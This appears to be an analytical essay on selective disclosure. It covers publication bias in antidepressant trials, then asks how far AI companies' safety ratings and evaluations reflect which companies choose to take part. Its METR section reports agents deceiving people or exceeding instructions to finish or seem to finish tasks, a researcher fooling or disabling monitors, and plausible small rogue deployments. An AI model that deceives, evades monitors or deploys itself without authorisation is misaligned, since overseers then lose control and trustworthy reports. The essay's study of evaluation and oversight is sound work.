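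Including the unpublished trials changed the conclusion about reboxetine, another antidepressant. Many European countries approved it from 1997 on, but the United States ultimately rejected it. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care later assessed the drug, and *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) reported the main findings.

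The institute would use unpublished data only if Pfizer, the manufacturer of reboxetine, agreed to list all the trials of the drug it had sponsored, provide full documents for those the institute selected, and let the institute publish the results. Without these conditions, Pfizer could have submitted only the trials that helped its case. Pfizer did not provide a complete list at first, and the institute knew this because other articles mentioned further trials. The institute counted at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients and had no access to the data for almost two thirds of those patients. It therefore concluded in its preliminary report that it could not make a meaningful assessment. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data.

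Eyding and colleagues could then analyze 13 trials with 4,098 patients, including unpublished data that made up 74% of the patient data. They compared the odds of various outcomes on reboxetine with the odds on placebo, so an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome, reboxetine against placebo | Odds ratio, published trials | Odds ratio, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patient recovered (remission) | 2.51 | 1.17 |
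| Patient clearly improved (response) | 2.47 | 1.24 |
| Patient left the trial because of side effects | 0.95 | 2.21 |

Neither benefit was statistically significant in the full data, but the extra withdrawals were. Reboxetine also did worse than the most commonly prescribed type of antidepressant, although the published trials had shown no significant difference. The researchers called the drug "an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant." Two earlier reviews had found that it worked better than placebo, but they covered only three of the new analysis's eight placebo-controlled trials, and an employee of the sponsor co-wrote each review.

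The distortion was larger than for the 12 American drugs mainly because much more of the data was missing. The remission figure of 2.51 came from only one published trial, with 254 patients, while six unpublished trials had nearly 1,900. Eyding and colleagues searched trial registries and the websites of the European and American regulators but found none of the missing trials, so in this case only the company could supply the data.

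### Can statistics reveal missing trials?

Statisticians usually don't have the regulator's files, so they have tried to detect and correct publication bias from the published results alone. The oldest tool is the funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large trials cluster around the true effect at the top, and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel.

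Publication bias removes points from one side of a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's estimated effect against its size. Suppose that a drug's true effect is 0.31 and journals publish only trials that show a significant benefit. A trial with 100 patients must find an effect of at least 0.39 to be significant, so published trials of that size average about 0.53. Trials with 1,600 patients nearly always reach significance, so they average 0.31. The funnel therefore leans to the right at the bottom, where the small trials are. It could also lean for other reasons, such as small trials enrolling sicker patients who benefit more.

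A method called trim and fill uses the funnel plot's asymmetry to estimate what is missing. Suppose six trials found effects of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the last two trials were small. The simple average is 0.45. If the method identifies the two small trials as surplus, it removes them, which lowers the average to 0.30. It then restores them and adds their mirror images on the other side of 0.30, at −0.1 and −0.2, so the final estimate stays at 0.30. The method assumes that the funnel would be symmetrical if every trial were included, and that the missing trials are those with the most unfavorable results.

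Selection models instead estimate how the chance of publication depends on the result. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy developed an influential version in 2019, with two ways to estimate this. The first compares original studies with their replications. If journals did not select results, replications would find larger effects as often as smaller ones, after adjusting for differences in precision. If results just above the significance threshold keep shrinking when other teams repeat the studies, selection is a likely cause. The second uses many studies of one question. It assumes that true effects are distributed the same way in precise and imprecise studies, so the results of imprecise studies should differ only by having more noise. A shortage of results just below the threshold then indicates selection. Both methods estimate only relative chances of publication, so they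 can't show how many studies are missing in total.

Using those chances, the researcher gives more weight to the kinds of results that are seldom published. In the antidepressant data, trials that were not positive were 40% as likely to be published as positive ones, so each one that was published should count 2.5 times. If every article had been accurate, journals would have shown 37 positive trials and 14 others, and weighting would have raised the 14 to 35, giving the correct figure of 51% positive. But journals presented 48 trials as positive and only 3 as not, and the same weights then give 86%, because weighting can correct for missing trials but not for misleading articles.

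All these methods need many studies of the same thing. Statisticians commonly advise against testing a funnel plot for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, because chance alone can make a small set look asymmetric or hide a real asymmetry. *Adjustment for reporting bias* includes funnel plots of the published trials for all 12 antidepressants and reports no asymmetry in any of them, although the FDA's files had already proved that the bias was there. One likely reason is that 51 published trials spread over 12 drugs leave about four points per plot. Another is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients against 153), so the missing trials were not concentrated among the small ones.

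In 2008, Turner and colleagues wrote that no available test could reliably detect bias or rule it out. Statisticians have since proposed new tests. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* applied one to these antidepressant trials and to a set of antipsychotic trials, because the FDA's files had already shown strong bias in the first set and weak bias in the second. Checking whether such a test works therefore still requires some cases where the complete record is available.

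### Registering trials before the results are known

Registration tackles the problem earlier, before a trial has results. Researchers enter the trial in a public registry, with its design and the main outcome they plan to measure. Readers can then see if the results were never published, and check whether an article switched to a different outcome. In terms of the disclosure models, a company that stays silent can no longer claim it never ran the test.

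A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months the next year. Researchers complied without any fines because they wanted to publish in those journals.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

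The researchers had chosen large trials because nearly all of them get published, so unpublished studies can't explain much of the fall in the success rate. They suspect the main cause was the choice of outcome. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify a main outcome, which left the investigators free to emphasize whatever had worked. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If those investigators had been free to present that outcome as the main one, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

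But all the registered trials were later ones, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for an added treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin found some other explanations less convincing. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after), and industry contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have favored positive results. They say their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

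Comparing registered and unregistered trials avoids part of this problem. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favorable main results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This gap is in the same direction as the fall from 57% to 8%, but much smaller. It isn't clean evidence that registration caused the difference either, since researchers who don't register their trials may differ in other ways. The gap was smaller still between trials registered before their main outcome was measured (64% favorable) and those registered later or not at all (76%), and it was not statistically significant in the study.

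### Compulsory reporting

Registration shows that a trial exists but not what it found, so a 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. When companies have posted all their results, outsiders have been able to see those that journals did not publish. For example, GlaxoSmithKline had to post the results of every trial it sponsored, so Sugarman, Loree and colleagues could use a complete set of results to assess its antidepressant paroxetine in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014).

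Many sponsors do not comply. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had no results in the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The share is close to the 31% of antidepressant trials in the 2008 study that never reached a journal, but the figures measure different things, since a trial missing from the registry may still have appeared in a journal. The public can now see which results are overdue, whereas Turner's team needed the FDA's reviews to learn that the unpublished antidepressant trials existed.

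The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results, but a count of missing entries can't show how many of them are unfavorable. European data suggest that neglect is also a cause. The European Union has a similar one-year rule, yet according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), 69% of the private-sector trials completed in France in 2021 and 21% of the public-sector ones had results in a registry within three years. Universities and public hospitals reported less often even though they have no share price to protect. American universities also have a patchy record. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, of which 46% had results in the registry. Counting journal articles and conference presentations, 81% had reported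 in some form within five years, so some of the gap was a failure to fill in the registry rather than secrecy.

Results are posted late even for drugs that reach the market. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year, on average, to be posted.

Weak enforcement probably contributes. Turner and colleagues wrote that more than $5 billion in accrued fines had gone uncollected by 2022. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, a campaign group petitioned the FDA to publish its preliminary warnings and to fine offenders. The agency agreed to publish the warnings but refused the request for fines. It still sends formal letters only a few at a time. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two from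 October 2026.

Reporting is better when the regulator has asked for a particular study and expects the results. The FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company do further studies. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and that the great majority of the results became public.

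### How far the comparison with AI goes

Turner's team had a complete file at the regulator, a common outcome measure, and a countable set of trials. Outside researchers studying AI safety have no equivalent file. Companies hold the results of their internal tests, and an external evaluator such as METR may see some of them, but rules restrict what it can disclose.

Even the FDA's file contains only the trials that companies ran to get approval in the United States, and both antidepressant studies covered only drugs that were approved. The completeness of a similar file for AI would depend just as much on when companies had to report. If they had to submit test results only for models they wanted to sell, the file would leave out models they used only internally.

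Outsiders can count the AI companies, but they may not know how many tests each one runs. The 2026 AI Safety Index covered nine companies, and anyone can see which of them ignored its survey. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, while a company can test its own AI model without anyone outside knowing. Without the total number of tests, an outsider can't calculate what share is missing, which both Meng's formula and the worst-case bounds require. A registry could help, but someone would have to decide which tests are important enough to register. Companies run so many small tests while developing a model that a rule covering all of them would be unworkable.

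Some parts of AI safety have common outcome measures. When several companies run the same public test of a dangerous capability, their scores are roughly comparable. But no shared scale exists for how well a company monitors its own agents or protects whistleblowers. The antidepressant trials also had placebo groups, which showed how patients fared without the drug. The nearest equivalent in AI is to test a model with and without its safeguards, which leading companies rarely do.

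A more basic difference is that the trials of one antidepressant all estimate roughly the same quantity, while each AI company has its own level of safety. The published trials therefore provide some evidence about the missing ones, but Anthropic's answers reveal little about xAI's practices, and a funnel plot of the companies that replied could not show where the others belong. Funnel plots and selection models might still work for a narrower question that many teams have studied, such as how much a particular safeguard reduces harmful answers.

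Medical researchers would have to recruit hundreds of new patients to check a drug trial, but anyone with access to a released AI model can repeat a published test on it, often within days. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models without the companies' help. Andrews and Kasy's first method needs replications like these, so outsiders could use it to estimate how selective the companies' published results are. They can't do this for unreleased models or for incidents inside a company.

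Medicine's figures don't provide a typical correction that a reader could apply to an AI study. The overstatement was about a third for the older antidepressants, more than 100% for reboxetine's effect on remission, and close to zero for the two newest drugs. To get figures for AI, somebody would have to compare a full set of internal results with what the company published, as Turner's team did. Companies might allow this more readily for a retired model, since its results are less useful to competitors. Turner's first comparison came four years after the FDA approved the last of the 12 drugs, and it was still useful because doctors were prescribing them. An audit of a retired AI model would come too late to protect that model's users, but it would show how far to trust the same company's next report.

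## Are the AI companies that take part in safety studies the better performers?

Until somebody audits AI companies' internal results, the best evidence comes from groups that have graded the companies on safety or openness. These groups also graded some companies that did not cooperate, so we can check whether the cooperative ones got better grades. The main difficulty is that a company may get a better grade for disclosing more, even if it is no safer.

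### Four rounds of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024. The evidence includes companies' own documents and survey answers, outside safety benchmarks, and news reports. Six to eight independent reviewers grade the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, although not every reviewer grades every domain. They apply an absolute standard and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

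The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, the first edition, included a survey of 85 questions, which only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI decided not to support the project. The survey for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* was less than half as long. This time OpenAI answered too, according to the institute's list of responses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered for the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*. Meta first answered for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, but xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not.

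Each cell gives a company's overall score and whether it answered the survey.

| Company | Dec. 2024 | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, no | 2.64, no | 2.67, yes | 2.66, yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32, no | 2.10, yes | 2.31, yes | 2.28, yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55, no | 1.76, no | 2.08, yes | 2.01, yes |
| Meta | 0.65, no | 1.06, no | 1.10, no | 1.32, yes |
| Z.ai | 1.11, yes | 0.62, yes | 1.12, yes | 0.88, yes |
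| xAI | 0.75, yes | 1.23, yes | 1.17, yes | 0.65, no |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37, no | 1.02, no | 0.47, no |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98, no | 0.87, no |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33, no |

The correlation between answering and scoring well (ρ in Meng's formula) went from negative to positive over these four rounds. It was −0.46 in December 2024, −0.09 in July 2025, 0.64 in December 2025 and 0.78 in July 2026. A researcher who had only the respondents' scores would have underestimated the average by 0.32 in the first round and overestimated it in the latest.

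Anthropic and Google DeepMind account for most of the reversal. If they had not responded in December 2025 but had kept the same scores, respondents would have averaged 1.53 and non-respondents 1.57. Both companies were already strong performers. Anthropic had the highest score in all four rounds, including the two in which it did not respond.

Readers could learn very little about the quality of a company's practices from a refusal that only pointed to its published work. Anthropic at first responded this way, which could be explained by countersignaling, in which a strong company stays silent because its record is evidence enough. But Meta gave the same response in 2024, when it had the lowest score of all.

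The recent correlation also depends heavily on the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025, respondents scored 0.84 higher on average than non-participants, but only 0.11 higher when those three are excluded. In July 2026, the difference was 1.25 with them and 0.52 without them. Among the weaker companies, answering was therefore almost unrelated to the score in December and moderately related to it in July.

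### What happened when Meta joined and xAI left

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta started answering the survey and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. These moves are weak evidence that answering improves a company's grade or its safety, because the scores were close enough for a small change to alter the ranks. In December, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, which is about the most that the indicator for answering the survey could add to an overall score by itself.

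The content of the answers mattered too. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Meta and Google DeepMind got some credit for policy details they shared in the survey and for related public material. Meta's governance grade rose from D to D+, even though reviewers criticized it for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company. Its grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing also rose. Its only grade to fall was for current harms, which the survey hardly covers.

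xAI's missing survey answers may have lowered its grades, which fell from D to F on governance and from C to D on information sharing. The Future of Life Institute reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Because the survey asks about safety teams, xAI may have had no such team or may not have described one. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of those companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

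But the companies may also have changed in ways unrelated to the survey. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and had extended its rewards for reporting flaws in its systems to cover some catastrophic risks. An improvement may itself lead a company to answer the survey, because it now has something good to report. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and replaced some reviewers.

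We can roughly estimate how answering affects a company's score from the five cases in which a company started or stopped answering. For each case, the table compares the company's change in score with the average change over the same period among companies that did neither.

| Company | What it did | Change in its score | Average change for the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Started, July 2025 | +0.78 | +0.22 | +0.56 |
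| Anthropic | Started, December 2025 | +0.03 | +0.27 | −0.24 |
| Google DeepMind | Started, December 2025 | +0.32 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Meta | Started, July 2026 | +0.22 | −0.17 | +0.39 |
| xAI | Stopped, July 2026 | −0.52 | −0.17 | −0.35 |

If we treat xAI's relative loss as the result of not answering, the average benefit of answering is about 0.22 points, less than a fifth of the 1.25-point gap between respondents and non-participants in July 2026. This estimate is very uncertain, because scores often moved by more than 0.22 points when a company's participation had not changed. DeepSeek, which has never answered, gained 0.65 points in one round and lost 0.55 in the next. That loss was slightly larger than xAI's, so xAI might have fallen just as far if it had answered.

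Disclosure can also hurt a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how external testing of its models related to its internal use of them, and it said that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate these risks before such use begins. Other companies may do the same as OpenAI but avoid criticism because they haven't disclosed it.

### The fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

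The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. Since 2024, the researchers have asked companies to report on every item. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, 74% of the companies contacted agreed in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 41.

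The researchers contacted 19 companies in 2024 and 23 in 2025, and did not score the same ones each time, so the apparent decline in cooperation and openness may partly reflect the change in sample. All seven companies that wrote reports in 2025 had also done so in 2024, so the researchers persuaded no new company to take part. Nine companies have scores for both years, and we can use these to separate the effect of the changed sample from changes in the companies' own scores.

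| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that were scored again in 2025, using their 2024 scores | About 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 scored in 2025 | 41 |

About two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore came from the change in the sample. The five companies that left the index had scored above average, and the four new ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5. The nine returning companies lost about six points on average. (The second figure in the table is approximate because Stanford CRFM says only that AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten points.)

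More than three quarters of that six-point average loss came from Anthropic, which lost five points, and Mistral, which lost 37. Both had stopped writing their own reports and left the researchers to compile them. The other seven companies lost an average of only one or two points, because gains at IBM (31) and Writer (16) offset large losses at Meta (29) and OpenAI (14). Another explanation for Mistral's fall is that its earlier score was for a model that anyone could download, while its later one was for a closed model.

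The test had also become harder. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36, and wrote 55 new ones. Companies could meet some of the old indicators with statements too vague to be useful, such as saying that a language model can generate text. A company with the same score in both years may therefore have become more open.

But harder questions cannot fully explain why companies moved so far apart on the same test. Meta and IBM were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025. Some companies also clearly disclosed less in 2025 than before. OpenAI stopped saying which company supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped reporting how much computing and energy it used for training. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although its Llama 2 report had described which kinds of harmful output it wanted the model to avoid. Even so, the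 17-point fall greatly overstates the change at a typical company.

#### Reports by companies and reports by researchers

In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. But three of the seven were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. The other four companies that wrote reports (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) averaged 36.5. Anthropic, which did not write one, scored 46, higher than any of those four.

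Writing a report raises a company's score because it can reveal information that outsiders could not find. When the researchers first asked for reports in 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, for 59% of the indicators about how companies build their models, such as training data and computing power, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point. The researchers also sent every company its provisional score and invited corrections, after which scores rose by almost ten points on average.

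To remove this advantage, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as whether a company publishes its terms of use or lets people download its model. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators and the others scored 3.5, a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the full index. This suggests that the companies that took part were more open even without their reports, although six indicators are too few to show exactly how much more.

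Even this comparison leaves out the ten companies that neither wrote a report nor received a score, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Since each could have scored anything from 0 to 100, the average for all 23 companies contacted could be anywhere from 23 to 66.

Writing a report is a form of the disclosure that the index measures. Companies that write reports should therefore score high almost by definition, so their high scores are only weak evidence that their models are safer.

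### Early and late signatories of the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

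| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

The companies that volunteered first scored best. Those that signed in September 2023 had only two months less than the July group to publish evidence, and both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories did anyway. If companies that are reluctant to sign tend to have weaker practices, those that never signed might score even lower, but the study did not score any of them.

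The early signatories were also a different kind of business from the later ones. Six of the seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) build leading models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and these six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, below the average for the September group. A company's size and the kind of models it builds may therefore explain the difference in scores better than its willingness to sign.

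The commitments also suited some companies badly. Several of the later signatories do not mainly develop their own models, so promises to guard a model against theft were less relevant to them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. But the scoring also helped some of these companies, because those with no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking such content.

A low score can also mean that a company kept its promises without telling the public, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could also earn a point for a constructive step even if something else it did worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got credit for working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. The study is fairly convincing evidence that early signatories documented more of what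 they had promised, but weaker evidence of how safely they behaved.

Another voluntary scheme shows a similar but weaker pattern. In the 2025 transparency index, companies that had signed all or part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI averaged 11 points more than those that had not. The code came out partway through the study, and Wan and colleagues do not think it affected the scores. If they are right, the gap reflects which companies chose to sign. Without IBM, though, the gap shrinks to about four points.

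### How much of the link is an artifact of disclosure?

One domain of the AI Safety Index, current harms, depends less on what companies say about themselves. Its grades rest largely on outside safety benchmarks and, since 2026, also on publicly reported incidents. If respondents got better grades only because they disclosed more, their advantage should be small in this domain and large in information sharing. The next table shows the difference between the respondents' average and that of the other companies. The figures for the two domains are approximate, because the institute published most domain results only as letter grades.

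| Edition | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | −0.48 | −0.80 | +1.25 |
| July 2025 | −0.14 | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| December 2025 | +0.84 | +0.10 | +1.25 |
| July 2026 | +1.25 | +1.22 | +1.35 |

In both rounds, the companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey were much more open than the rest, but did not do meaningfully better on current harms. They did worse on current harms in December 2024, and their advantage a year later was negligible. Part of their lead in openness in 2024 was automatic, because the institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step, or roughly 0.3 points, if it did not engage with the survey.

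In the July 2026 results, by contrast, respondents' lead on current harms was about as large as their lead overall. This is the best evidence so far that participants really are safer in some respects. Alibaba Cloud was an exception, with the same C− as Z.ai and a better grade than Meta. Much of the gap comes from xAI and Mistral, which both failed. Reviewers criticized Mistral over its benchmark results and xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Neither problem depends on how a company fills in a questionnaire. Still, the same reviewers saw all the evidence and may have judged secretive companies more harshly throughout.

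Whether a company takes part varies from study to study, which weakens the evidence. In spring 2025, both the Future of Life Institute and the transparency researchers asked Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu for information. Each project got what it had asked for from three of the seven, and only OpenAI cooperated fully with both. Google and Meta wrote transparency reports but skipped the safety survey, while xAI and Zhipu answered the survey but wrote no report. Anthropic also wrote no report, but it worked extensively with the transparency researchers to correct the one they wrote, so recording participation as yes or no can misrepresent how much a company cooperated.

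Which companies look best also depends on what a study measures. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores for the White House commitments. On the transparency index, the five members scored averaged 38, compared with 42 for the other companies, because the members disclosed much less about how they build their models.

The three leaders of the safety index took part in METR's early 2026 study of internal AI agents, as did Meta, which was then sixth of eight. Companies with strong documented safety practices seem more willing to take part now than they were in 2024. For the nine companies in the July 2026 index, the correlation of 0.78 is strong, and the survey itself probably explains only a small part of it. It is much less certain how far the correlation reflects safer models rather than better-documented practices, because the current-harms grades clearly support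 it in only one of four rounds. The correlation is also too unstable to apply from one study to another. For example, using the 2026 figure to correct the 2024 survey would have lowered an average that was already too low.

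## What can be learned from a study when companies control what is published?

METR needed permission to study the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and in return it gave the companies some control over what it published. Its *Frontier Risk Report* lists these terms, so we can work out how each affects what readers can conclude.

### How the pilot worked

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out in May.

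METR asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite safeguards. On means, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an adversary's actions. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

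The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The best models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where a monitor can read it, so METR thinks these models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

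METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company prioritized shutting it down.

The companies could not veto these conclusions. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval.

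### Four of four, or four of five?

A company could leave the pilot without METR telling readers, as long as it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for publication. METR describes this approval as coming after the private reports, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay.

There is no evidence that any company left, but the report names only the four that finished, so readers can't tell whether others joined and then left. American health plans in the 1990s could also see their scores before deciding whether to release them, but researchers could count the plans that withheld theirs.

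Suppose a company does not appear in a study like this one. Before the study, it had a one in five chance of having a serious weakness and, whether or not it had one, an even chance of joining. Suppose also that companies that join leave half the time if the evaluator finds a serious weakness, and never otherwise.

| What readers know about the missing company | Chance that it has the weakness |
|---|---|
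| It never joined | 20% |
| It joined and left | 100% |
| Neither | 27% |

Silent exit protects a company that left, partly by shifting a little suspicion onto companies that never joined. It also biases the published results, which cover only the companies that stay. In the example, 20% of the companies that join have the weakness, but only 11% of those that stay do, so the evaluator would publish about half the true rate. The bias would be smaller if companies also left for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a staff shortage.

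The option to leave may also attract companies that would otherwise refuse to join, and some of them will stay even if the results are bad. METR says it offered silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. Without knowing how many joined, readers can't tell whether the option made the participants more representative or less.

METR found evidence that agents at four companies might start a small rogue deployment, and including a fifth company could not have changed that. But agents at a fifth company might have had the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust, which METR found that agents at the four lacked.

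### Model variants that drop out unseen

The same problem can arise within a single company if it tests several versions of a model and outsiders hear only about the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the Chatbot Arena ranking, describes a case of this. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. The paper found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish a score only for the one they preferred. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release.

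Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are all equally good. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest of 27 scores for identical models will be about 20 points too high. If the variants' true quality also typically varies by 10 points, the top scorer will look about 28 points better than the average variant, and about half of that lead will be luck.

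LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed the analysis. It said that it had publicly announced its private testing policy, that the policy was open to all developers, and that testing helps them find the version people like best. It also argued that a released model keeps collecting votes, so an early lucky score does not last. This last point holds if enough new votes come in. If a variant wins with 3,000 votes and then receives 27,000 more, a 20-point boost from luck shrinks to 2. Some of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

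Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, and new voters keep testing the models it ranks. Nobody automatically repeats a company's internal safety tests, so if a company published the best of 27 safety scores, any inflation from luck would go uncorrected until an outsider tested the model again. METR's pilot left less room for this kind of selection because it asked for each company's most capable internal model, although METR presumably had to rely on the company to identify it.

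### Redactions and omitted claims

Companies in the pilot could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It did not disclose the redaction of some interesting details that supported its key claims.

Suppose an evaluator has descriptions of ten incidents, six of them serious, and the company removes four of the serious ones. Readers see six incidents, two of them serious, and unless they are told that some are missing, they have no reason to doubt that the serious share is a third, when it is actually 60%. If the evaluator tells them that four are missing, they can work out that the true share is between 20% and 60%.

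METR assured readers that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It could make that judgment because it had seen the evidence before the companies removed any of it. But the assurance doesn't cover other questions that readers might use the published examples to answer, such as which kinds of incident are most common. Anonymizing an incident does less harm than removing it, since readers still learn that it happened, but they can't tell whether two anonymous incidents come from the same company.

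METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. A commenter on METR's post wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR sometimes left out weak, unflattering claims. This is good practice if an evaluator treats weak, flattering claims the same way, but METR mentions leaving out only unflattering ones. Suppose an evaluator has five flattering and five unflattering minor claims, each 60% likely to be true. About three of each would be true, but if the evaluator dropped only the unflattering ones, readers would see five flattering claims and no unflattering ones.

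Because METR avoided comparing the companies, its report is less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know which one is weakest. But a company with poor results has less reason to leave the study or redact its results if readers can't tell which company they belong to. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between detailed findings about an unusually good group of companies and vaguer findings about a more typical group.

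The lack of a veto is the main safeguard against this, because companies could withhold facts but not stop METR from publishing its overall judgment. Some of METR's other work has had weaker protection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. They also say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review. This is reassuring about the published review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, readers would have seen no such statement.

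METR does publish criticism of companies it works with. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

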